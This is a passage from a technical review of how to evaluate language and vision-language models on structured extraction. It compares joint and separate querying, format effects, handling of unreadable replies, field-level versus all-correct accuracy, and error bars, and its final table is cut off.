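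The difficulty of the problems may explain part of this conflict. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points on school maths, but by far more on hard competition problems:

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

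The detailed prose prompt included the same steps as the JSON prompt but did not require a format. Its longer instructions lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and requiring JSON lowered it by a further 28. Fan's explanation is that formatting uses capacity needed for reasoning when a model has little to spare. However, Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without JSON, so an evaluator could not have predicted from their accuracy which one would become less accurate with it.

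Format matters for images too, though the measured effects are smaller. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had six commercial models extract fields from about 1,200 images, using either plain instructions or the structured-output mode of the developer's API. Field accuracy was 1.7 to 5.1 points lower in structured-output mode for all six models. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of editing text in images, free-form answers scored about 4 points higher than JSON on average across four models, with a gap of 8.7 points for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Claude. Markdown, a lighter format, scored about as well as free-form text.

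Effects of this size could create or hide many of the differences between joint and separate querying described in earlier sections. ROPE's forced template ruled out garbled formatting as the cause of LLaVA-13B's accuracy loss, but other models may react differently.

### Field descriptions and room to reason

A JSON schema can also describe each field, which gives the model information that a bare question lacks. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested how much models rely on these descriptions. The models had to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, so they needed the category definitions. GPT-4.1 scored 77.1% when the definitions were only in the schema and 89.6% when they were in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede the user's request. Most other models did about equally well either way.

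Wrong field descriptions can greatly reduce accuracy. When the system prompt gave the right definitions but the schema swapped them, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1% and GPT-5.5 from 100% to 73.3%. A joint prompt with an outdated field description could therefore score lower than separate questions because of the description, not because the questions were asked together.

The most useful change was to make the model write an explanation in a reasoning field before giving the label. With the definitions only in the schema, this raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points in the five configurations that had room to improve. GPT-4.1 went from 77.1% to 97.9%. The test was small, and each message had only one label. In further tests with several fields, Lin found no reliable effect from where the definitions were placed.

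A joint prompt can lead the model to write out more of its reasoning, or leave it less space to do so. Some joint replies in Loem and Hosaka's study contained written-out calculations, which may have helped. But a joint reply has to fit all its answers within one output limit. If the limit is 1,000 tokens per reply, five separate replies can use 5,000 tokens in total, while a joint reply can use only 1,000. Much of Haiku's loss in Fan's test came from replies that the output limit cut off.

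### Wording and order

Rewording a prompt changes answers even when the fields and format stay the same. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) had two text models fill in the same form from hospital discharge notes, using three prompts. One described the task in prose, one told the model to quote evidence before answering, and one was a questionnaire with a narrow question for each field. The form included 17 flags, such as whether the patient had been in shock, with the options "yes", "no" and "not documented". It also asked for the main reason for admission, chosen from a list of 47.

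For the flags, Murin measured agreement between pairs of prompts with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of notes on which two prompts led to the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each prompt produced each answer. If two prompts lead to the same answer on 90% of notes but would do so on 80% by chance, kappa is only 0.5.

| Agreement between prompts | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4 |
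|---|---|---|
| Flags with three options (median kappa) | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Flags with "no" and "not documented" merged (median kappa) | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Main reason for admission (same answer) | 68% to 74% | 88% to 89% |

More than two-thirds of the disagreements on flags were between "no" and "not documented". The same problem arises with receipts, where a model might report a missing service charge as zero or leave it blank. Rewording the prompt changed the main reason for admission that GPT-5.4 gave on about one note in eight.

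These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Before the main measurements, Murin had a model rewrite the questionnaire to reduce its disagreements with the other two prompts, so prompts written independently would probably agree less.

The questions in a joint prompt also have to be put in some order, and results from only one order can be misleading. Guo and colleagues tested their decoding mask with three orders. The gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were 4.7, 2.2 and 2.9 points. The changes for Gemma-4-12B were +1.4, −0.4 and +0.3 points, so a test with only the first order would have suggested a benefit that the other two did not confirm. On GQA, they used ten orders, with each question appearing twice in each of the five positions.

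Long joint outputs can also contain right values in the wrong place. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) tested text models on JSON outputs with 64 and 96 entries. The failures came from a few whole entries that the models left out or misplaced, and putting the input in order eliminated these failures. Five fields on a receipt are much easier, but a model that skips one line of a numbered list may still shift every answer after it. This can't happen when each question gets its own reply.

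### When a program cannot read the reply

A grading program has to find the answers in a reply before it can check them. If it can't read a reply, one field is lost when the questions were asked separately, but the whole record is lost when they were asked together.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, counted unreadable replies separately from wrong values. They had 22 open models turn e-mail-style messages into JSON, with and without an enforced schema. In the table, the first two rows count replies and the last two count individual errors:

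| Outcome | Schema in the prompt only | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct replies | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Failed replies | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement removed nearly all the failures but did not produce more correct replies. Some of the extra wrong values come from replies that no program could have read without enforcement, and which would therefore have had no values to count as wrong. This can't explain all of them, because DeepSeek-R1 14B had only one failed reply without enforcement, yet its correct replies fell from 433 to 364 with enforcement.

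The prompt-only method leads by less than one point if failed replies count as wrong and by about three if they are excluded. Each column contains about 22,000 replies. Tenckhoff and colleagues calculate their document score by multiplying the share of correct replies by the share that did not fail. This penalises failures twice, since a failed reply is already not correct. A model with 40% correct and 20% failed replies would score 32%.

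Other researchers use different rules. Murin excluded unreadable replies, Guo and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, and Lee and colleagues first tried to recover the answer with a simple text search. The choice can decide which way of asking wins, as in this invented test with 100 receipts and five fields each:

| | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 | 100 |
| Unreadable replies | 10 | 10 |
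| Fields lost | 10 | 50 |
| Fields correct | 420 | 405 |
| Field accuracy, unreadable replies dropped | 420/490 = 85.7% | 405/450 = 90.0% |
| Field accuracy, unreadable replies counted as wrong | 420/500 = 84.0% | 405/500 = 81.0% |

Joint querying scores 4.3 points higher than separate querying when unreadable replies are dropped, but 3 points lower when they are counted as wrong. Dropping them also means that the two scores cover different receipts. Suppose the ten receipts lost under joint querying were long and crowded, and that separate querying got only 25 of their 50 fields right, with no unreadable replies among them. Separate querying would then have got 395 of 440 readable fields right on the other 90 receipts, or 89.8%, so nearly all of joint querying's 4.3-point lead would have come from leaving out the ten hardest receipts.

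Unreadable replies do cluster in this way. In the tissue study, about 7.7% of replies to the nine-way prompt contained no usable probabilities, mostly because the model gave zero for every type. These replies were concentrated in the two tissue types with the least visible texture. When Sinhal and colleagues counted them as errors, the nine-way prompt's accuracy loss grew.

### A clean comparison

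A fair test on the 100 receipts would ask for the same five fields on every receipt, use the same field names and descriptions in both kinds of prompt, and let the model leave a field blank. If the joint reply is JSON with five entries, each separate reply should be JSON with one entry. Guo and colleagues similarly attached rules such as "Answer with a number in digits" to the relevant question, so that the question read the same in either prompt.

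The joint prompt should rotate through five orders, so that each field appears once in each position. Reasoning should be on for both ways of asking or off for both. When it is on, the budget can reasonably be matched per reply or in total. An equal limit per reply gives separate querying five times the total budget, while an equal total gives each separate reply a fifth of the joint reply's budget. Running both would show whether the result depends on this choice.

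Evaluators should decide how to score unreadable replies before they see any results. Counting them as wrong best reflects what a user gets, unless the user's software would retry. In that case, prompts with one question and prompts with several should get the same number of retries. Evaluators should also report the number of unreadable replies and the accuracy on questions that got readable answers under both kinds of prompt.

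Evaluators should run each prompt several times because many commercial models choose their words partly at random. Comparing two runs of the single-question prompts shows how often answers change even when the prompt stays the same. Only repair (wrong answers becoming right) and damage (right answers becoming wrong) beyond that level can count as effects of asking the questions together.

The analysis should then pair the answers question by question and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole receipts, since the fields on a receipt are not independent. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI agents that take orders, shows why the uncertainty matters. Enforcing a schema raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 4.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.7 to +9.3, which includes zero.

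Guo and colleagues come closest to this design, but they switched reasoning off, used a single order for their main results and always took the model's most probable next token, so they would have learned little from repeating runs. With three runs, the receipt test would need only 1,500 prompts for joint querying (100 receipts × 5 orders × 3 runs) and 1,500 for separate querying (100 receipts × 5 fields × 3 runs).

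## How field accuracy and all-correct accuracy are related

Even in a fair test, one way of asking can give higher field accuracy while the other gives higher all-correct accuracy. This happened on SROIE, a set of receipts with four fields that are easy to tell apart. When Loem and Hosaka put all four questions to Llama-3.2-11B in one prompt, the model got slightly fewer fields right than when they asked each question separately, but it got every field right on slightly more receipts.

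### From fields to records

Suppose a record has k fields, and the model's accuracies on them are a₁, a₂, …, aₖ. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the all-correct accuracy A is the product

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ

A model that gets each of 11 fields right 95% of the time would have an all-correct accuracy (A) of 0.95¹¹, meaning it would get every field right in about 57% of records.

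*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to tasks with many steps to find how long a task can be before success drops to a given level. If every field has accuracy a, all-correct accuracy drops to one half at ln(0.5) / ln(a) fields, which is about 14 fields at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. Raising the accuracy of each field by 4 points therefore allows about five times as many fields before all-correct accuracy drops to one half.

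Errors are rarely independent, though. Without that assumption, the field accuracies only set limits:

max(0, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ A ≤ the lowest of a₁, …, aₖ

All-correct accuracy, A, cannot exceed the accuracy of the hardest field, because a record counts as correct only if that field is right. A reaches its lower limit when every error falls in a different record. With 11 fields at 95% accuracy each, the error rates add up to 55%, so at most 55% of the records contain an error and A is at least 45%. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of records, A is 95%.

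These limits are close together when errors are rare, but can be too far apart to be useful when errors are common. On the everyday scenes of GQA, the models tested by Guo and colleagues averaged about 64% field accuracy whether they were asked one question or several per prompt. With five questions per scene, the share of scenes with every answer right could have been anything from 0% to 64%. The product rule would put it at 11%. Similar field accuracy doesn't show whether the two ways of asking also led to similar all-correct accuracy.

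The missing information is how the errors are distributed over the records. Let e be the average number of wrong fields per record, and w the average number of wrong fields in a failed record, meaning one with at least one error. Then

A = 1 − e / w

This follows because dividing the total number of wrong fields by the average number per failed record gives the number of failed records. In the example with 11 fields, e is 0.55, so A is 45% if every failed record has one wrong field (w = 1) and 95% if every failed record has all 11 fields wrong (w = 11). Independent errors give w = 1.28. All-correct accuracy can therefore rise because the model makes fewer errors or because the same number of errors fall in fewer records.

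The formulas with a₁ to aₖ require every field to be scored on every record. They don't apply directly to CORDv2, because its receipts differ in which fields they have. All SROIE receipts have the same four fields.

### More wrong fields, fewer failed receipts

These are Llama's results on the 347 SROIE receipts, with the limits and the product worked out from the field accuracies:

| | Separate | Joint |
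|---|---|---|
| Company name | 92% | 92% |
| Address | 98% | 95% |
| Date | 100% | 100% |
| Total | 90% | 91% |
| Mean field accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Lower limit for all-correct accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Product of the field accuracies | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Upper limit for all-correct accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Measured all-correct accuracy | 81% | 83% |

All-correct accuracy was 2 points higher with joint querying than with separate querying. If errors had been independent under both methods, it would have been 1.6 points lower. With separate querying, all-correct accuracy matched the product of the field accuracies and was close to the lowest value those accuracies allow, so hardly any receipt had two errors. With joint querying, it was 3.5 points above the product.

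Separate querying produced about 69 wrong fields in 66 failed receipts, an average of 1.05 errors per failed receipt. Joint querying produced about 76 wrong fields in 59 failed receipts, an average of 1.29. The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, but rounding can't explain the difference, because the counts consistent with those figures give at most 1.14 errors per failed receipt for separate querying and at least 1.22 for joint querying.

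Under joint querying, there were about 17 more wrong fields than failed receipts, and about 17 wrong addresses. These numbers would fit if every wrong address was on a receipt that also had a wrong company name or total. The name and address are usually next to each other at the top of a receipt, so a model that misjudges where one ends could get both wrong. Other combinations of errors fit too, and Loem and Hosaka don't report which receipts failed.

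The differences are also well within sampling error. For two independent samples of 347 receipts, the 95% margin on the difference in all-correct accuracy is about 5.7 points. A paired test would be more sensitive, but under McNemar's test, a net gain of seven receipts would be statistically significant only if at most 11 receipts had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The fall in mean field accuracy amounts to only about seven fields out of 1,388. The case illustrates that the two scores can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't prove that joint querying had this effect on Llama.

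When errors are rare, clustering has little effect on all-correct accuracy. On the same receipts, Qwen2-VL-2B's field accuracies under separate querying were 100%, 100%, 99% and 95%, so its all-correct accuracy had to be between 94% and 95%, and the measured score was 94%.

### Why asking together can move the errors

Errors cluster somewhat even when every field has its own prompt, because some images are hard to read. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a study of confidence scores for extracted fields, attributes extraction errors to the document rather than the model, which can give confident answers even when the source is unreadable. A crumpled receipt is likely to cause several errors whether the fields are requested together or separately.

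Joint querying can add a second kind of link. For two fields, all-correct accuracy splits into three parts:

A = a₁a₂ + B + W

The first part is the product of the two field accuracies. B, the between-record part, is the covariance across records of the model's chances of getting each field right. It is positive when records that are hard for one field tend to be hard for the other. Suppose both fields have 80% accuracy and the model's answers to the two fields on any given receipt are independent. If all receipts are equally hard, all-correct accuracy is 64%. If the model always gets both fields right on half the receipts and has a 60% chance of getting each field right on the rest, all-correct accuracy is (100% + 36%) / 2 = 68%, so B is 4 points.

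W, the within-record part, is the average covariance between the two answers when the model reads the same record again and again. Under separate querying with independent random draws, W is zero, because neither run has access to the other. Under joint querying the answers share a prompt and a sequence, so W can be positive or negative. (If the model always takes its most probable token, repeated runs give the same answers and W is zero for both. Joint querying can then change the clustering only through B, by changing which records go wrong.)

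Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for links of this second kind in small text models. Each model answered the same set of questions in 30 to 100 passes, and Ali checked whether some questions tended to be right or wrong together. Ali detected no link in 12 tests that used a separate random seed for every answer, but found one in all three tests where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. For instance, Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters from the shared examples.

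Ali's questions were still in separate prompts, and answers to a joint prompt share much more than answers to separate prompts do. The test would probably have missed a link confined to a few questions, and most records have only a few. The test does suggest that evaluators should give each separate prompt its own seed, because otherwise answers meant to be independent can share errors through the random numbers.

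The order of the answers matters too. For a joint reply, the probability that everything is right can be written as

A = P(1 right) × P(2 right, given 1 right) × P(3 right, given 1 and 2 right) × …

Each factor covers only replies with no mistake so far, so mistakes after the first one lower field accuracy but not all-correct accuracy. If a model mislabels the first of five objects and then repeats that label for the other four, where it is also wrong, it gets five fields wrong but only one record.

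Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes can cause later ones. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and edited the history so that a chosen share of the sums were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. The effect is weaker in long factual answers. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that one unsupported statement made the next more likely to be unsupported, but had no lasting effect on the rest of the answer. Where earlier errors do cause later ones, comparing field accuracy makes joint querying look worse than it is for someone who needs complete records.

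Joint querying can also trade field accuracy for complete records without any such knock-on errors. Imagine a smudged receipt on which the subtotal is either 40 or 43, the tax 5 or 8, and the total 45 or 48. The subtotal and tax must add up to the total, which leaves three possible readings, and suppose they are equally likely:

| | Subtotal | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
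| Reading 2 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Reading 3 | 43 | 5 | 48 |
| Best separate answers | 40 | 5 | 48 |

Each separate answer is the most likely value for its field and has a two-thirds chance of being right. But 40 and 5 don't add up to 48, so the three answers can't all be right, and exactly one is always wrong. A model that gives the first reading as a whole has a one-third chance of getting all three fields right, and otherwise gets two wrong. Its expected field accuracy is 5/9, or 56%, which is lower than the 67% for separate answers, but its all-correct accuracy is higher, at 33% instead of 0%.

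Each set of answers is the best possible for one of the two scores. No one has shown that VLMs weigh readings like this. The example also can't explain the SROIE result, because a company name and a total don't constrain each other. But on receipts with several related amounts, a model that keeps its answers consistent will tend to get several of them wrong together.

In generated survey data, individual values can improve while the relations between them get worse. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes language models inventing survey respondents, either one or ten per request. In one comparison, asking for ten brought the distributions of individual answers closer to the real ones in all six settings, so an evaluator who checked one variable at a time would have preferred it. But in the main experiment, asking for ten also exaggerated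 the correlations between answers, raising the error in them by 48% to 58% for one model and by 114% to 127% for the other.

### Error bars when fields share a record

Clustering also affects how precisely a test measures field accuracy. The usual formula for the standard error treats 347 receipts with four fields each as 1,388 independent observations. If errors tend to fall in the same receipts, the formula understates the standard error.

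Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups. For fields grouped into records, the formula can be written as

SE = (1 / N) × √(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²)

where N is the total number of fields, n is the number of records, and D for each record is the number of fields the model got right minus the number expected from the overall field accuracy. With four fields and an accuracy of 95%, the expected number is 3.8. A receipt with one error has D = −0.8 and adds 0.64 to the sum, while a receipt with two errors has D = −1.8 and adds 3.24. Two errors therefore widen the error bar much more when they share a receipt.

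Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. For records of k fields, it is

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of two fields in the same record. Dividing the number of fields by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones, and the standard error grows by its square root.

If no SROIE receipt had more than two errors, Llama's design effect was about 0.9 under separate querying and 1.3 under joint querying. The 1,388 fields in the joint run would then give about the same precision as 1,070 independent ones. The standard error of mean field accuracy would be roughly 0.6 points for separate querying and 0.7 for joint querying, so a difference of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance.

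Larger effects are common. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, had Claude Sonnet 5 extract fields from the text, not the images, of receipts and forms, including 800 CORD receipts with about 17 fields each. At the confidence thresholds Gurram examined, the design effect was between 1.84 and 2.45, which roughly halves the effective number of fields. Miller reports a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

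All-correct accuracy largely avoids this problem because each record has only one score. Its standard error is √(A(1 − A) / n), or about 2.1 points for an accuracy of 81% on 347 receipts. Receipts from the same shop may still fail together, in which case the evaluator should group them by shop.

One can compare joint and separate querying by applying Miller's method for paired data to the difference between their scores on each field, again grouped by record. Repeated runs on the same receipt don't add new records, so they all belong in one group.

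Resampling does the same job with less algebra. The evaluator draws 347 receipts at random from the 347 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps each receipt's fields and both sets of answers together. The evaluator then computes the scores, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way. One set of resamples gives intervals for field accuracy, all-correct accuracy, and the gap between all-correct accuracy and the product. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) used resampling for that gap in a test on museum objects.

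Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when a test has few groups, so small tests need more caution. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. The comparison of joint and split prompts on PFAS regulations had only 20 documents. *Position* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It found that clustered intervals also fail on small tests, and it recommends a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups.

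### The same scores under other names

Researchers in multi-label classification, where one item can have several labels, have used both scores for years. They call all-correct accuracy subset accuracy, and instead of field accuracy they usually report Hamming loss, the share of labels the classifier gets wrong, which equals 1 minus field accuracy. *Ensemble Methods for Multi-label Classification* (2013) calls subset accuracy very strict but considers it useful when classification is one step in a chain of processes, as in automatic bookkeeping. *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) still reports both measures.

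In dialogue state tracking, a system fills in slots, such as the destination and date of a trip, as a conversation proceeds. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns after which every slot is correct, and slot accuracy scores each slot separately. Both metrics remain standard, according to *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026).

Results from a 2019 competition, in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), show how far systems with the same average can differ on complete states. Average goal accuracy is the competition's version of a per-slot score:

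| System | Average goal accuracy | Joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Team 9 | 97.1% | 86.5% |
| Team 14 | 92.2% | 77.3% |
| Team 12 | 92.0% | 73.8% |
| Baseline | 56.0% | 25.4% |

Teams 14 and 12 were 0.2 points apart on the average but 3.5 points apart on complete states. Partial credit for near matches on some slots may explain part of this, but a difference in how the errors clustered could produce the same pattern.

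Unlike receipt scoring, joint goal accuracy can count every later turn as wrong after one early mistake, because the state accumulates over the conversation. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) examined a system that ended 642 of 999 test dialogues with an incorrect state. In most of these, the first error came near the beginning, and later turns scored zero even if the system handled them correctly.

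Slot accuracy has the opposite problem, which does carry over to documents. *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey, notes that slot accuracy tends to overstate performance because most slots don't come up in a given turn, and a system gets credit for leaving them empty. The same can happen when an evaluator asks for a fixed list of fields on every receipt. Suppose a receipt lacks four of nine fields, and the model leaves those blank but misreads one of the other five. Field accuracy is then 8/9 (89%) if blanks count and 4/5 (80%) if they don't, while the all-correct score is zero either way.

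## What strict scoring reveals in current benchmarks, and where it misleads

In *Pothen*, a benchmark revised in November 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed nine VLMs photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. A single prompt asked for five fields of each object's catalogue record: title, culture, period, origin and creator. The models' mean field accuracies ranged from 36.16% to 49.82%, but they got all five fields right for only 2.13% to 7.87% of objects.

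These are five of the nine models:

| Model | Mean field accuracy | All five right | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 49.82% | 7.03% | 3.12% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.61% | 7.60% | 2.73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.88% | 7.87% | 2.47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.10% | 7.38% | 1.96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.16% | 2.13% | 0.57% |

The last column uses a version of the product rule. Multiplying GPT-5.4-mini's five field accuracies gives 2.07%. But some catalogue records have no period, origin or creator, and a model gets credit for a blank field if it expresses uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated the product separately for each pattern of blanks and averaged the results, which gives a baseline of 2.47%, or about 19 objects. GPT-5.4-mini got 59 objects completely right. All nine models beat their baselines, by 1.57 to 5.42 percentage points, and the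 95% interval for each difference was above zero.

The excess shows that correct fields tend to fall on the same objects. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models attribute these objects as a whole and don't work out each field separately. But some objects may be easier in every field, which would produce the same clustering even if the model chose each answer independently. Eight of the nine models had their highest complete-record accuracy on East Asian objects, and the baseline doesn't allow for differences between regions.

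A side test also suggests that the models didn't recognise most of these objects individually. GPT-4.1-mini claimed to identify only 16 of the 750 objects, and Jiang and colleagues could verify three of those claims, yet it got every field right for 57 objects. A fully correct record doesn't always require a maker's name, because the museum names no maker for 327 objects, and "unknown" or a tentative answer counts as correct for those. On the 423 objects with a named maker, GPT-5.4-mini's creator accuracy was 13.5%, compared with 39.1% overall.

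Jiang and colleagues also report that 83.52% of correct creator answers came with at least one wrong field, which they take as a sign that models fail to bind facts about an object together. This figure needs a baseline too, which is the rate expected if errors in different fields were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, the baseline is about 95%, but the observed rate is about 80%. The model's correct answers therefore tend to occur together, but not strongly enough to produce many complete records.

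Qwen3-VL-Flash leads on mean field accuracy and GPT-5.4-mini leads on complete records, but their intervals overlap on both scores. The results are also in doubt because a language model graded the answers. On 584 outputs that people also graded, the language model found 27 complete records and the people found 25, but their rankings of the nine models had a correlation of only 0.28. The human graders found just one complete record among GPT-5.4-mini's 75 outputs in that sample.

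Every model received the same joint prompt, so the results don't show whether separate questions would have produced more or fewer complete records. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were also small versions, and the companies' flagship models might do much better.

### Forms, messages and long documents

Strict scoring also distinguishes between models that get nearly every field right. For *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,777 US government forms with a median of 11 fields. They filled in blank forms with invented values, so they knew what was on each page. Each prompt listed all the wanted fields, and an answer had to match exactly after minor clean-up.

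| Model | Fields correct | Perfect forms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34.2% | 29.3% |
| h2oVL Mississippi 800M | 34.2% | 5.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o are less than two points apart on field accuracy but almost 14 points apart on the share of forms with every field correct. Qwen3-VL-2B and h2oVL have the same field accuracy, yet Qwen3-VL-2B got five times as many forms entirely right. When Qwen3-VL-2B failed, it tended to fail on the whole form, with about 11 fields wrong, often because it returned part of the field list with its answers or instead of them. The h2oVL model returned the right structure but left about half the fields empty, so its errors were spread over nearly all the forms.

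Tenckhoff and colleagues introduced their document score for text messages. It is the share of correct replies, with a deduction for failed ones. They introduced it because field-level scores can stay high even when every document contains a small error, and many systems accept only fully valid output. With the schema in the prompt, GPT-4o had a document score of 0.52 and a field-level F1 of 0.96. The messages had about six fields on average, and 473 of GPT-4o's 995 replies had at least one wrong field, so it got at most about 93% of the values exactly right. The F1 is higher because it gives partial credit for similar text and credit for correct field names. Phi3.5 had an F1 of 0.95 and a document score of 0.03. The small Phi3 models often failed to return usable JSON, so Phi3.5's F1 probably leaves out the failed replies.

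A third benchmark requires text and images to be right together. *Query-Driven Multimodal Information Extraction from Long Documents* (Gao, Xia and Yang, 2026) used documents averaging 60 pages from specialist fields such as archaeology and medicine. A model had to find each item that a query asked for, give its text value and draw boxes around the matching pictures. An item counts as jointly correct only if the text is right, the number of boxes is right and every box overlaps the true one by at least 75% (shared area divided by total area). A softer version also accepts a reply with too few boxes. The strict scores below are F1 averages over queries, where 1 is perfect.

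| System | Text | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.615 | 0.518 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro in a three-stage workflow | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.4 in the same workflow | 0.763 | 0.725 | 0.653 |

When the models worked alone, the joint score was almost the same as the image score, so it mostly measured how well they drew boxes. The models usually found the right page (0.881 for Gemini). Some of the box errors may come from the set-up, which combined several pages into one picture when a document exceeded the image limit. The text score also depends partly on the boxes, because the graders first paired answers with the true items by how well their boxes overlapped.

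The joint score is most informative for items that the document describes but doesn't picture, where the correct answer is the text with no box. GPT-5.4 got the text right for 76.7% of these items but the whole answer right for only 54.1%, because it attached pictures that didn't belong to the items. A text-only score would have counted those answers as correct.

### Scoring questions in pairs

Some visual benchmarks score small groups of questions together so that models earn less credit by guessing. Suppose a benchmark asks the same yes/no question about two images, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. A model that always says yes gets 50% of the questions right but none of the pairs. Scoring by pair is all-correct accuracy with each pair as a record. The questions are paired to expose shortcuts like this one, not because a user needs both answers.

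The best-known example of strict scoring is *Winoground* (2022), which has 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, and each fits only one of the images. The text score requires the right caption for both images, the image score requires the right image for both captions, and the group score requires all four choices to be right.

Guessing passes the text score a quarter of the time, and the image score equally often, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) notes. It passes the group score a sixth of the time because most models give each combination of image and caption a number for how well they fit, and the group score requires the two correct combinations to have the two highest numbers. Only one of the six ways to choose two combinations out of four meets that requirement.

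Models can do worse than chance under strict scoring. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that CLIP, which rates how well a caption fits an image and produces no text, had a text score of 31.25%, an image score of 11.00% and a group score of 8.75%. A model that always rates the same image higher, regardless of the caption, would get half the individual choices right but have an image score of zero.

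*Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) shows how much this kind of bias can lower a group score. Changing only how the pairs are scored, with the same stored image and caption data, raised a CLIP model's group score from 9.0% to 31.0%, equal to its text score. The new scoring couldn't fix the remaining 69% of items, which failed because the model scored the wrong caption higher.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score understates what models can do. They ask only whether the correct matching as a whole gets a higher total than the swapped one:

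s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁

where s₁₂ is the fit between image 1 and caption 2. Under this rule, GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38% on Winoground, and SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, rose from 10.25% to 67%.

The new rule is easier to pass by luck, since guessing succeeds half the time. A common correction is (score − chance) / (1 − chance), which gives 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect model. After this correction, GPT-4.1 scores 64% under the old rule and 83% under the new one, so most of the gain remains. But the new rule also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. That is reasonable when someone is matching two captions to two pictures, but a user who has one picture and wants to know whether a caption is true doesn't have that information. For the same reason, GPT-4.1's uncorrected 91.38% under the new rule isn't directly comparable with the human estimate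 of 85.5%, which used the stricter score.

### Choosing a score for the use

All-correct accuracy fits records that go unreviewed, as in the bookkeeping example, while field accuracy fits when people correct the output field by field. Many real uses fall in between, and a simple cost formula covers them. Let h be the cost of handling a failed record at all (finding it, opening it, apologising to the customer), and c the cost of correcting each wrong field. With all-correct accuracy A and e wrong fields per record, the average cost per record is

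cost = h(1 − A) + ce

If the handling cost h is zero, only field accuracy matters, however the errors cluster. If the correction cost c is zero, only all-correct accuracy matters. On the SROIE receipts, Llama-3.2-11B's joint answers had about seven more wrong fields than its separate answers but seven fewer failed receipts. If those small differences are real, joint querying saves seven handling costs and adds about seven corrections, so it is cheaper when h is greater than c.

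The formula treats all wrong fields alike, which is unacceptable for a prescription. Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, point out that a dose of 500 in place of 50 looks to a pharmacist exactly like a correct reading. A score based on text similarity would give this answer two-thirds of the credit. They therefore grade the medicine table pass or fail, give partial credit elsewhere, and sort invented entries by how dangerous they are. Four models read 200 handwritten Indian prescriptions three times each:

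| Model | Correctness | Invented medication entries | All invented entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 68.10% | 600 | 1,771 |
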